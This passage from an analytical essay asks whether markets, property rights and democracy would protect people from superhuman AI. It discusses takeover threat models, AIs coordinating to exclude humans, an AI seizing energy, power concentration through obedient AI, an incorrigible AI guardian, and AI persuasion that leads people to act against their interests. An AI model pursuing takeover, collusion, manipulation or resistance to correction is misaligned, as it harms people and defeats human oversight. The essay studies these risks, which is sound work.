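There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review of studies on trade and war between countries found that about twice as many linked trade to peace as found the opposite. The pattern is real but modest, and all the evidence comes from humans, who have other reasons to avoid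 violence against the people they trade with.

### When trade stops protecting people

Even in Salib and Goldstein's best case, war remains possible. If one side is going to attack, the other does better by attacking too. Let q be the AIs' estimate of the chance that humans will trade peacefully, and V the value of long-run trade to them. The AIs do better to trade if

q × (V − 5000) > (1 − q) × 1000

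If V is 6,000, they must think peace more likely than war. If V is 15,000, a chance of peace of about 9% is enough. Either side may therefore misjudge the other and start a war that neither wants. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting rights early, while AIs are still weak, because humans would then be giving something up, which would show that they mean it.

They also reassure readers that early rights would not trap humanity. If AIs did something frightening, people would probably unite against them, and the rights would be unlikely to stop them. This reassurance is in tension with the rest of the argument, because AIs could read it too, and a right that people would abandon after a scare gives an AI less reason to trust them.

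The peace also fails if AIs become powerful enough to attack with almost no losses. Salib and Goldstein think only an extraordinary AI could do this, since it would have to win quickly, with little risk, before people could destroy anything it wanted. They suggest that people could keep an AI's losses from war high, for example by building a system that would cripple advanced chip production after an attack. This might hurt the AIs badly while letting people live much as before.

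Trade could also end, although comparative advantage, the principle that led the surgeon to hire a slower typist, can keep people employed even if AIs do every job better. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, every hour of computing it spends steering a repair robot is an hour it can't spend finding primes. It may do better to hire a human technician, who needs food rather than chips, and pay her with a vaccine formula. The better it becomes at finding primes, the more an hour of its computing is worth and the more it can gain from hiring her.

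The result changes if the AI is short of energy. It can repair its own servers with less energy than the technician needs to stay alive, so it would rather seize the world's power supply than share it with her. The worry is practical, because people and data centres already draw on the same electricity grids. Salib and Goldstein reply that a very capable AI might remove the shortage by inventing better power plants. That is possible, but people's safety then depends on which resource is scarce at the time.

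Rights could also make matters worse if an AI used its earnings to grow so strong that it no longer needed peace. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to privacy, or to improve or copy themselves without oversight. They would also require AIs to keep records of their computing and bar them from weapons and political influence. They think the risk is worth taking because moderately powerful AIs without rights would attack anyway, so rights can at worst postpone the war. This argument depends heavily on the first matrix. If the default is an uneasy peace instead of a war, giving AIs wealth could create a new danger.

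### The fear of setting a precedent

The peace that Salib and Goldstein describe depends on people still having something to sell. In *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, Guive Assadi argues that AIs with property would respect human property even after human labour had become worthless. He reasons that if a group of AIs robbed humanity, every AI would have to wonder whether it might be next. Many would then stop investing, which would leave less for the robbers to buy.

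Assadi's example is Alaska, which has about a trillion dollars of wealth that the federal government doesn't own. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war. Some of them like Alaskans, but Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would trust American property rights afterwards. Assadi also points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized industry without compensation, took crops from peasants and banned private trade. The economy collapsed, and Lenin soon retreated from these policies. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse came from the attack on property.

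On this view, the owners don't need to be equally strong or sophisticated. Amazon has far better lawyers and software than someone selling ice cream on a beach, yet the ice-cream seller doesn't have to worry that Amazon will take their cart.

The fear of setting a precedent won't stop AIs from taking people's property if the AIs can draw a line that clearly keeps their own property safe. Assadi considers three such lines. First, one AI might become so powerful that no one else matters. Assadi thinks this would require AI to improve itself explosively through software alone, and puts the chance of that at 5–10%. Second, AIs that are much better than people at acting together might respect only one another's property. Assadi expects AIs to keep having trouble trusting one another, because neural networks are too opaque for one AI to verify another's intentions by inspecting it. Third, AIs might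 recognise property rights for all AIs and no humans. Assadi asks why AIs would side with all other AIs when many of them would be working in mixed groups with people.

Such lines have held before. Under President Andrew Jackson, the United States took the lands of the Cherokees and other tribes that had signed treaties with it. Assadi stresses that this hurt Americans, since other tribes stopped believing their offers and the wars went on longer. Yet white settlers kept buying and selling land without fearing for their own farms, because everyone could see that the policy was aimed at the tribes.

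Assadi accepts that total expropriation may have made sense for the British who colonised Tasmania. Assadi infers from such cases that the danger is greatest if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs suddenly meets humanity, and smaller if many kinds of AI develop gradually inside human organisations. Denying rights to all AIs could give them a reason to unite, as slavery did for the people who revolted against Rome and in Haiti.

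Unlike Salib and Goldstein, Assadi also thinks property rights would improve alignment. A company that had to pay wages to its AI could recover its costs only if the AI wanted to give the money back, so the company would have a commercial reason to build AIs that wanted to. That might work, but an AI that willingly gives its wages to its maker is close to being a tool again, and the precedent argument needs AIs that care about keeping what they own.

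### Testing liberalism one argument at a time

In *Liberalism Forever*, published in August 2026, the same two authors widen the case from AI rights to liberal government as a whole. Goldstein and Salib take the standard arguments for markets and democracy, identify what each one depends on, and ask whether advanced AI, explosive industrial growth or the settlement of space would remove it. This is a better test than asking whether liberalism feels suited to the future, because it lets a reader accept some of the arguments and reject others. Their verdicts are roughly these:

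| Standard argument | How it fares in the far future |
|---|---|
| Markets gather dispersed information | Holds |
| Markets allocate goods efficiently | Holds where governments can correct market failures |
| Markets reward innovation | Holds unless new ideas run out |
| Elections pool voters' knowledge | Weakens |
| Elections push rulers towards public goods | Holds |
| Votes for the poor make promises of redistribution credible | Probably holds, and may matter more |
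| Elections correct errors | Grows stronger |
| Democracy helps people with different values to compromise | May matter more |

Goldstein and Salib begin with Karl Marx's failed prediction as a warning. Marx saw real trends in early industrial society, including pressure on wages and the accumulation of capital, and predicted a crisis that would end capitalism. Instead, wages rose and power spread more widely. In their words, Marx "could not solve for the equilibrium", meaning he projected these trends forward without allowing for how markets and voters would respond. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have guessed that a coal miner's descendants might work as ultrasound technicians.

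The comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts that hold institutions fixed while technology changes, but a weaker reason to expect the same response next time. When workers won much of what Marx thought impossible, factories still needed them and they could strike. Goldstein and Salib expect voters to demand redistribution again if AI takes their jobs, but striking may give those voters less leverage.

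Goldstein and Salib take their argument about information from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Much of the information an economy needs is in people's heads, and they can't simply report it. A woman may not know how much she would pay to live ten minutes closer to work until she sees two flats at different prices. In Hayek's stronger version, the answer doesn't exist until she chooses. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a clever planner, even with enough computing power to combine far more data than the Soviet planners did, would still lack information that markets draw out.

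Goldstein and Salib add that even a perfect planner couldn't improve on the efficiency of an ideal market. Under the right conditions, a competitive market is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Real markets fall short because of problems such as monopolies, pollution and the cost of making deals. They expect AI to make deals cheaper and pollution easier to measure.

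Both points support markets more than they support people's place in them. A market in which only AIs traded could still gather information and allocate goods well. An economy in which people owned almost nothing could also be Pareto efficient, as long as nobody could make them better off without making an AI worse off. Goldstein and Salib propose that governments redistribute wealth, so their case for markets depends on their case for democracy.

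The one argument they clearly give less weight to is that elections pool knowledge. If each of 101 voters has a 60% chance of picking the better of two policies, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. That is impressive compared with a single fallible minister, but less so compared with an AI adviser that is right 99% of the time.

Error correction doesn't require voters to be so wise. Goldstein and Salib think it will become more valuable, because the future will be harder to predict and a dictator who lives for centuries could keep a bad policy in place that whole time. They also point out that democracies can change their rules, through new voting systems or constitutional amendments. But a greater need for correction doesn't make it easier, and the conditions that increase the need may also make correction harder.

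Goldstein and Salib make a similar argument about disagreement. The future may contain enhanced humans, copies of human minds and many kinds of AI, with a wider range of goals than people have today. Elections and legislatures give such groups ways to compromise, and rights protect the smaller ones. The argument doesn't require everyone to become more virtuous, since markets can serve people's preferences even when the traders are selfish. It extends Hanson's preference for law over values to a whole political system, and it has the same weakness, because it works only if the groups prefer compromise to taking what they want.

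They measure liberalism against its alternatives rather than perfection. In one example, a small group with good morals seizes power and has a 20% chance of creating a society half as good as the best possible one. On average, that is worth 10% of the best. A liberal society that is certain to reach 45% is a much better bet, even though it will never reach 50%. This is a sensible way to choose between political systems. But the coexistence argument also requires liberal institutions to keep the peace between people and superhuman AI, which they could fail to do even if they were the best choice available.

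## The view that superhuman AI would break these institutions

People who think liberal institutions would fail disagree about how. Some expect AI systems with goals of their own to take what people own. Others worry more about AI that does exactly as it is told, because whoever commands it could ignore everyone else. Still others expect people to lose influence gradually, without anyone seizing power, as companies, governments and culture no longer depended on them.

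### Deals that leave people out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the book's website, responds to the hope that AIs would respect human property because they need property law among themselves.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the number of AIs is hard to predict and may not be large. One system might make a breakthrough and use its head start to take control of the world. Several might merge into one mind, or build a single successor to pursue a combination of their goals. Yudkowsky and Soares also count a million copies working towards the same end as one AI, because the copies don't seriously compete. They think it unwise to rely on AIs having trouble cooperating.

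They then consider a society of separate AIs with something like property law. A farmer who takes eggs from a hen in his barn doesn't become known as a thief, and his neighbour will still lend him a ladder. Two AIs could likewise keep every promise to each other and take whatever they wanted from people. This challenges Assadi, who thinks AIs would leave human property alone for fear of setting a precedent. The precedent would worry only those who might be next, and the farmer's neighbour has no reason to think his own property is at risk.

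Yudkowsky and Soares add that people never respected the property of dodos, and until fairly recently often ignored the property of people from other cultures. In the peace treaty of 1783, for example, Britain ceded to the United States territory west of the Appalachians, including the homelands of Native nations that had fought on the British side. The treaty didn't mention those nations. Britain and the United States had just spent eight years at war, but they still agreed on a division of land that left out the people living there.

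AIs might find such deals easier to make than governments do. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect each other's minds for dishonesty, redesign themselves so that others could check them, or jointly oversee the building of a third AI that both trusted. People couldn't take part, because they wouldn't know how to design a trustworthy mind and couldn't tell a fair proposal from a swindle. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes the ideal version of Yudkowsky's idea, in which the AIs read each other's code, negotiate terms that give each one as much control over the future as it could expect, and adopt a single goal that reflects the agreement.

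Nobody knows whether AIs will be able to read each other's minds. Assadi expects neural networks to remain too opaque for that. But the argument about the hen holds even if he is right, since farmers can't read each other's minds either. To leave people out of a deal, AIs only need to tell them apart from other AIs.

Salib and Goldstein's formula for what each side can expect from a war shows how little people could demand from superhuman AIs. Suppose people had one chance in a thousand of winning, and the war would destroy 1% of the resources. If they fought, people could expect about 0.1% of the resources and the AIs about 98.9%. Both sides would still gain from a settlement, but the AIs would do better by fighting than by giving people more than about 1.1%.

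Trade wouldn't necessarily protect people from superhuman AI. Comparative advantage explains why a surgeon gains by paying a typist who types more slowly than she does, but it assumes she can't make the typist work for nothing. As *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out, nobody has to trade with people they can rob or force to work. On this view, superhuman AI would remove the conditions for both deterrence and trade, because people could neither hurt the AIs nor offer them anything the AIs couldn't take.

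Yudkowsky and Soares's other example is a city whose laws put ordinary mice in charge. The mice make decisions by running across a board with options written on it. The law requires the human residents to obey, and most of the property belongs to the mice and must be used for their benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with nearly all the real power, though they don't claim to know when the mice would lose it or what would replace the old laws. They think this arrangement is unstable, and that a world in which people own almost everything and superhuman AIs do as people say would be unstable too.

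The example shows that a law offers little protection when only the stronger party can enforce it, but the mice are weaker than the people they represent. Unlike mice, people can notice a broken law, hire a lawyer and choose the city's first residents, at least while AI is still weak. Some very weak owners do keep their property. A two-year-old who inherits a house usually still owns it at eighteen, although any adult could outwit her. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that other adults care about children and enforce the law for them, but then the prediction about the mice depends on the stronger party not caring about them. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, also on the book's website, they accept such an exception themselves, writing that AIs that coordinate would leave people nothing unless one of the AIs already cared about them.

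### An obedient AI and its owner

In *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, independent researcher Michael Dickens assumes that someone has solved the problem of making an AI do what its controller wants. He argues that the danger then comes from the controller.

Dickens imagines that DARPA, the US military's research agency, develops the first superintelligence and that the head of the programme decides to seize power. The AI could defeat the army if the president ordered it to capture the data centres, and DARPA could ignore any law Congress passed requiring it to hand over the system. Dickens thinks it more likely that the government would take the AI from a private company on a pretext of national security. In either case he expects a global dictatorship in practice, even if the country that developed the AI first was a democracy.

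Dispersed force fails first. If one obedient system can do the jobs of all the police officers, clerks and bankers whom a defiant mayor needs, the mayor no longer depends on people who could refuse. *Liberty by Design* warns for similar reasons that "human-powered tyranny may be the default outcome of a machine-powered world". The other mechanisms soon fail too, because a ruler who commands a stronger force than the police can ignore court rulings and stay in office after losing an election.

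The owner may not have to fight. *Could a company overpower nations* describes a government that staffs itself with AI loyal to the company that made it, which would be like having foreign double agents run the whole government. The company could also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. This is more plausible if AI improves quickly, since a slower pace would give others time to catch up or step in.

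Goldstein and Salib are less worried about early advantages. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie built enormous leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Competitors found better methods, and democracies can break up a firm that becomes too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil. This is a good answer to worries about ordinary monopoly, but Standard Oil obeyed the Supreme Court because the government was much stronger than the company. Dickens's argument is about what happens when a government doesn't have that advantage over a company.

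Readers of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum raised other objections. One noted that the United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't establish stable governments there. The same reader pointed out that people inside an organisation have their own interests, and some would leak, sabotage or defect if their director tried to seize power. Both points are strong while a ruler still needs human helpers, but weaker against an AI that can do the work of the soldiers, administrators and informers whose loyalty those governments couldn't secure. Another reader observed that data centres depend on their host country for energy and staff, which would constrain any AI that wasn't nearly self-sufficient. The reader also thought that building a nearly self-sufficient AI would take long enough, perhaps 5 to 15 years, for democracies to adapt.

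### Two ways out and what they require

Dickens sees two ways for liberal democracy to survive. One is for AI to improve slowly. This works only if control of AI is widely distributed at every step and no new generation is strong enough to overpower all copies of the previous one.

A follow-up in August 2026, *On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties*, turns this into a procedure:

1. Give everyone a personal AI assistant that is smart but not superintelligent.
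2. Make a slightly better one.
3. Give everyone that one too, and repeat.

A developer who withheld a new model would risk a fight with the rest of the world, and would lose it. Dickens wants each person to have an AI, rather than the majority controlling a single one, which it could use to impose its wishes on everyone else.

The condition on each new generation depends on numbers as well as quality. If fighting strength simply added up, the public would be safe as long as

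N × S > n × s

where N is the number of old models in other hands, S is the strength of each, and n and s are the same figures for the developer's new model. Suppose other people hold a million old copies of strength 1, and the developer can run 20,000 copies of the new model. The public then wins if the new model is less than fifty times as strong. But strength often doesn't add up. In 1999 more than 50,000 people voted on moves in a chess game against Garry Kasparov, who was then world champion, and he still won. The owners of a million old models would also have to notice the danger and act together.

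Dickens puts the procedure's chance of working at perhaps 1–10%. The best models need supercomputers, which grow more expensive with each generation, and developers have strong incentives not to share their models. Many developers are also trying to build AI that improves itself, which could produce the kind of jump the procedure has to prevent. Dickens thinks the procedure would need a binding international treaty, monitoring of AI chips and a way for other countries to shut down a project that broke the rules. At that point, he argues, it would be safer and no harder to agree to pause AI development altogether.

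The other solution is for the superintelligence itself to protect liberal democracy and refuse any order that would violate people's civil liberties. A small group would still control its training, so outsiders would have to constrain that group before it had an AI powerful enough to resist them. Dickens suggests laws requiring developers to let auditors inspect their training and to train the AI to value liberal democracy. He admits it isn't obvious how such laws would work or who would enforce them.

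An AI like this would also have to refuse correction on this one point, even from its makers, because otherwise they could order it to stop protecting democracy. AI researchers call this property incorrigibility, and it would make any mistake in the AI's instructions permanent. Britain, for example, was due to hold a general election by 1940, but Parliament kept postponing it until the war in Europe was over. An AI with a fixed instruction to protect elections would have had to decide whether the delay was a reasonable emergency measure or the start of a dictatorship, and nobody could have overruled it. Dickens also worries that an AI that locked in liberal democracy would rule out any better system people might discover later.

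One reader suggested that an AI's makers could keep an obedient AI researcher in-house and ask it to design the incorrigible guardian. Another replied that this only moves the problem, because people would then have to trust the researcher.

### Losing influence without a seizure

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even without a sudden jump in AI capability, an AI that sought power, or a dictator who used AI to seize it. In their view, the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers and so can't ignore people for long. They think that replacing human work and thought with AI would weaken both people's ability to steer these systems and the systems' need for people.

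A simple economy shows how this could happen without making anyone poorer. At first, households spend 80 euros a year and companies spend 20. The companies then replace their staff with AI and buy mostly from one another, so their spending grows by 10% a year while household spending stays the same. After 15 years, companies spend about 84 euros and households still spend 80. After 30 years, companies spend about 349 euros, and households account for less than a fifth of the total. If prices haven't changed, households can buy as much as before, but firms have much less reason to consider them when deciding what to produce. If companies and households also compete for land and electricity, prices are likely to rise, which would make households poorer.

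Culture has needed people in a more basic way. An idea can spread even if it is bad for those who hold it, but until recently it could spread only through people. The Shakers, an American religious group that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. AI can write songs, news and advice, choose who sees them and keep people company, so a belief could spread widely while depending much less on how well its human believers were doing.

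*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that the loss of influence begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It says social media algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but the only source it cites for this is from 2014. The claim that culture comes first is also hard to test, since people might start relying on AI for news because their employers already rely on it for other work.

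The state has needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. If the government in the simple economy taxes all spending at the same rate, the share of its revenue that comes from households falls from 80% to about 19% over those 30 years. People can still vote, but a government that ignores them has less to lose. Scholars usually test this claim by looking at oil-rich rentier states, which depend little on their citizens' work or taxes, but they disagree about what these cases show.

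A loss in one area makes losses in other areas harder to repair. Voters who have lost their jobs could ask the government to tax AI companies. By then those companies may provide most of its revenue, fund the election campaigns and run the services through which voters get their news. If the government gives in, it may let the companies automate more of its offices, leaving fewer human officials who could object. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such losses could become practically irreversible and leave people unable to meet even their basic needs.

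Aligning each AI with its user wouldn't be enough to prevent this. A manager who asks an AI to cut costs gets lower costs, and so does the manager of a rival company. Neither asked for a society that no longer needs workers, but a company that kept its workers out of principle might lose its customers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects this to how people use chatbots today. Teams of people and AI can drive purely human teams out of business if they work faster or better, even if their work fits human values less well than people's own work would.

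Goldstein and Salib include gradual disempowerment among the forecasts that, like Marx's, pay too little attention to how institutions respond. But Kulveit and colleagues also address those responses, claiming that governments and companies respond to people partly because they need them. Goldstein and Salib's reply works only if voters act before that need disappears, or if elections alone are enough to make governments responsive.

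*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios because they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI while human power declines. That assumption is a serious problem for scenarios in which institutions collapse, because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power stations and courts that enforce contracts. It matters less if the institutions keep running smoothly but stop serving people.

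### What each argument assumes

| | Misaligned AI | Concentrated control | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms that fail first | Deterrence and exchange | Dispersed force | Exchange, then votes |
| Capability needed | AI that could defeat humanity | AI that could defeat all of its owner's opponents | AI that replaces people in most work |
| Speed needed | Any, if AI ends up far ahead | Fast, or slow with AI in few hands | Any |
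| Number of AI systems | One, or several that cooperate | One dominant system, or many under one owner | Usually many, in competing organisations |
| Needs misaligned AI? | Yes | No | No |

The speed row may seem surprising for misaligned AI, since people often associate this danger with a sudden leap. Yudkowsky and Soares say the gap between what people and chimpanzees can do is enormous, however smoothly it opened up. They also think it hardly matters whether people face one AI or a group that acts together. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition between companies is enough to keep people losing influence, even without a sudden leap or cooperation between AIs.

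Because of these differences, a good answer to one argument may not answer the others. A reliable way to make AI obey its owner would remove the danger from misaligned AI, but the owner could still misuse it. Sharing AI widely enough to prevent a dictatorship wouldn't stop competing firms from replacing their workers. Keeping people in well-paid jobs wouldn't protect them from a misaligned AI that could defeat the army.

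The arguments aren't fully independent, however. Dickens takes the military premise from Yudkowsky and Soares, so evidence that superhuman AI couldn't defeat a modern state would weaken both cases. It would barely affect Kulveit and colleagues' case, which doesn't involve a war. All three arguments assume that AI will keep improving until it outperforms people at most important work, an assumption Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

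Overlooking this shared assumption can make the combined case look stronger than it is. Suppose someone gives each argument a 30% chance of being right. If they were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

Now suppose that AI has a 50% chance of improving that far, and that each argument then has a separate 60% chance of being right. Each still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one is right falls to

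0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) ≈ 47%

The remedies can also conflict. Keeping several companies similarly capable would make it harder for any of them to overpower a government, but *Could a company overpower nations* notes that this is in tension with efforts to prevent an AI takeover. Dickens acknowledges that sharing powerful AI widely would increase the risk of misalignment and misuse, and that many superhuman agents with different goals might fight wars or threaten one another with torture. Restricting AI to a few careful developers would reduce some of these risks but give those developers the power he fears.

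## Whether AI can outdo people who use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI shouldn't be compared with unaided people, as it usually is, because people can use AI too. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they deny that AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people acting with its help.

If they are right, much of the case against liberal institutions weakens. A misaligned system that tried to outwit the police would face officers with software about as good as itself. Some people would still have better AI than others, but courts and markets already deal with people who have better lawyers and more money. But if human involvement only makes AI less effective, the officers would have to choose between losing and handing the work to a machine.

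### Why most tasks might not be like chess

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines play chess far better than people, and that a player with a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. They attribute this mainly to speed, and they think most work doesn't depend on fast calculation or quick reactions. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and leave people in charge of the rest.

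Their other reason is chance. Suppose a governing party has a 70% chance of winning an election, and nothing anyone could learn beforehand would narrow this down. We can score forecasters by the square of their error, so that 0 is perfect. A forecaster who says 70% will score 0.21 on average, and one who says 60% will score 0.22. In general

expected error = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

where p is the true chance and q is the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor call the first part irreducible error. In this example it makes up 0.21 of the weaker forecaster's 0.22, so even a perfect AI could improve on her by only 0.01. They think people are already close to this limit in many areas.

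The value of p is hard to know. A farmer looking at the sky might give rain a 30% chance, while a meteorologist with a radar image gives it 95%. Part of what looks like chance to the farmer is missing information. The formula sets a limit for someone who knows everything that can be known beforehand, and nobody has measured how far the best human forecasters are from that limit.

Based on this view, they predicted in April 2025 that AI won't meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections (particularly when the people work in teams). They admitted that the predictions were hard to make precise, because it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. "Meaningfully" is vague too. The predictions are still worth testing because they concern two abilities that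 people who fear AI often mention.

### Forecasting

The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments that come close to testing the first prediction. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes one held between January and April 2026. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their track records, answered 99 questions that AI forecasting programs, or bots, also answered. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on other questions, so a bot couldn't join through a lucky run on these 99. It then combined each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median.

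For a question whose answer turned out to be yes, the bots' score was

100 × ln(b ÷ h)

where b is the probability the bot team gave to yes and h is the probability the human team gave. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the people did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, added a further season. The last column below converts each average score into a probability. If the professionals had given the actual outcome a 50% chance, it is the chance the bots would have given.

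| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The bots went from a clear loss to a near tie in about a year. Neither 2026 result is statistically significant, so luck in the choice of questions could easily explain the professionals' lead. That doesn't prove the teams were equally good, but the spring result would almost certainly have shown a gap as large as the one in 2025. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, equivalent to the bots giving between 47.6% and 51.2% where the professionals gave 50%.

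People still led the individual rankings. Nine of the top ten forecasters were human in spring, and six were in summer, including the top four. Adding more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

So far, the first prediction has held. But we would expect a near tie both if the two sides had reached the limit set by chance and if the bots were about to overtake. The change between spring and summer was too small to show which is true. If chance is the limit, the bots' scores should stay near zero; otherwise, the bots should be clearly ahead within a few seasons. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a success rate means little by itself because it depends on how hard the questions were, so we can only compare forecasters with one another. A tie therefore can't show how far both teams are from the best possible forecast.

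The tournament also differs from the prediction. Its questions covered Tesla's deliveries and the price of petrol as well as politics. More importantly, Metaculus hid the bots' forecasts from the professionals, so nobody learned whether a professional who could see them would have beaten both teams. The bots' result is more impressive because they had ninety minutes for each question, while the professionals had three days.

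Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to anyone. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had won it for the first time, and AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on political questions, said in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they were now close. He works with an AI forecasting company, Preseen, whose system had come third in the spring Cup. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that more than a thousand people entered that spring contest. Winning against so many entrants usually takes some luck, so the team comparison is better evidence.

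A different test gives some support to the idea of a limit. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically tied with them. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

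ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, which anyone could copy. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on the site had demonstrably beaten the price, and 442 had done worse. This is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect if the price already contained nearly everything anyone could know. But the price may become more accurate if better AI systems start betting, so it isn't a fixed limit.

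Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concluded in November that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions. It is less clear how well AI answers conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional questions matter more for power. For example, a general gains much more from knowing what would happen if he attacked than from knowing that a war is likely.

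### Persuasion

A chatbot can change someone's mind about bus fares much more easily than it can get them to hand over their savings. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that researchers often measure only the easier kind of persuasion. In their example, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, some tests asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI, and others tried to get them to give a £20 bonus to charity. Believing a claim requires no sacrifice, and people often give to charity without any pressure, so neither kind of test shows that AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

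AI is fairly good at changing opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But the participants only reported their views on political issues, so the experiment doesn't test the prediction.

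Another experiment from 2025 comes closer. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct answers in a quiz while a chatbot or another person tried to talk them into a particular answer. The human persuaders had a financial incentive to succeed. When they argued for a wrong answer, the chatbot succeeded more often than the human persuaders, and the quiz takers earned less as a result.

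These quiz takers acted against their own interests, though only because they believed something false. Fraud works in much the same way, since its victims usually think they are making a good investment or helping a relative, so the result is more worrying than a donation to charity. But the sums were small, and the human persuaders were ordinary participants, whereas the prediction is about trained people. Someone about to transfer their savings might also stop to call their bank or their daughter. On the other hand, the chatbot was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that is now far from the best. The experiment casts some doubt on the second prediction but doesn't refute it.

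### What a person adds

The gap is larger in medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) compares the company's system MAI-DxO with a group of generalist physicians on simulated cases, which both worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was reportedly right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

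The physicians had reference materials, so they were better equipped than if they had worked from memory, but they didn't have MAI-DxO. To find out whether people still add anything, researchers would have to compare the system alone with physicians who could see its diagnosis and overrule it.

We can work out what those physicians would need to do. Let a be the share of cases the system gets right. Suppose a physician replaces a wrong diagnosis with the right one in a share r of the cases where the system errs, and replaces a right diagnosis with a wrong one in a share w of the others. The physician improves the result only if

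(1 − a) × r > a × w

If a is 83%, r must be nearly five times w. A physician who corrects 30% of the system's mistakes but spoils 10% of its correct answers would lower its accuracy from 83% to about 80%. One who spoils only 2% would raise it to about 86%. If the system were right 99% of the time, r would have to be more than 99 times w. A chess player with a strong program is in roughly this position. She may see real weaknesses in its suggestions, but she will do better if she never overrules it.

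So people can always match AI's performance by accepting whatever it tells them, as long as they can act on it fast enough. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore easily be right about performance but wrong about control. A physician who spots the system's mistakes is still a check on it. One who always agrees will do as well as the system when it is working to help the patient, and as badly when it isn't. The coexistence argument depends heavily on which kind of physician is typical, and we can't tell that from a team's overall accuracy.

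The evidence from mathematics is mixed. The First Proof project tests AI on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. In a round reported in June 2026, the best model got six or seven of the ten problems right (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). The organisers picked problems that someone had already solved, so this result doesn't show that mathematicians would have scored ten. The tests also aren't meant to show what a mathematician and an AI could do together. The rules for a later round in October, in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), allowed each system one attempt at each problem with no further interaction.

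Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows what a person and an AI can achieve together. It fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a tool that makes people more powerful. It would fit less well if Claude could have found the proof without Alpöge, but a single success can't show whether that is so.

### Is "superintelligence" like "larger"?

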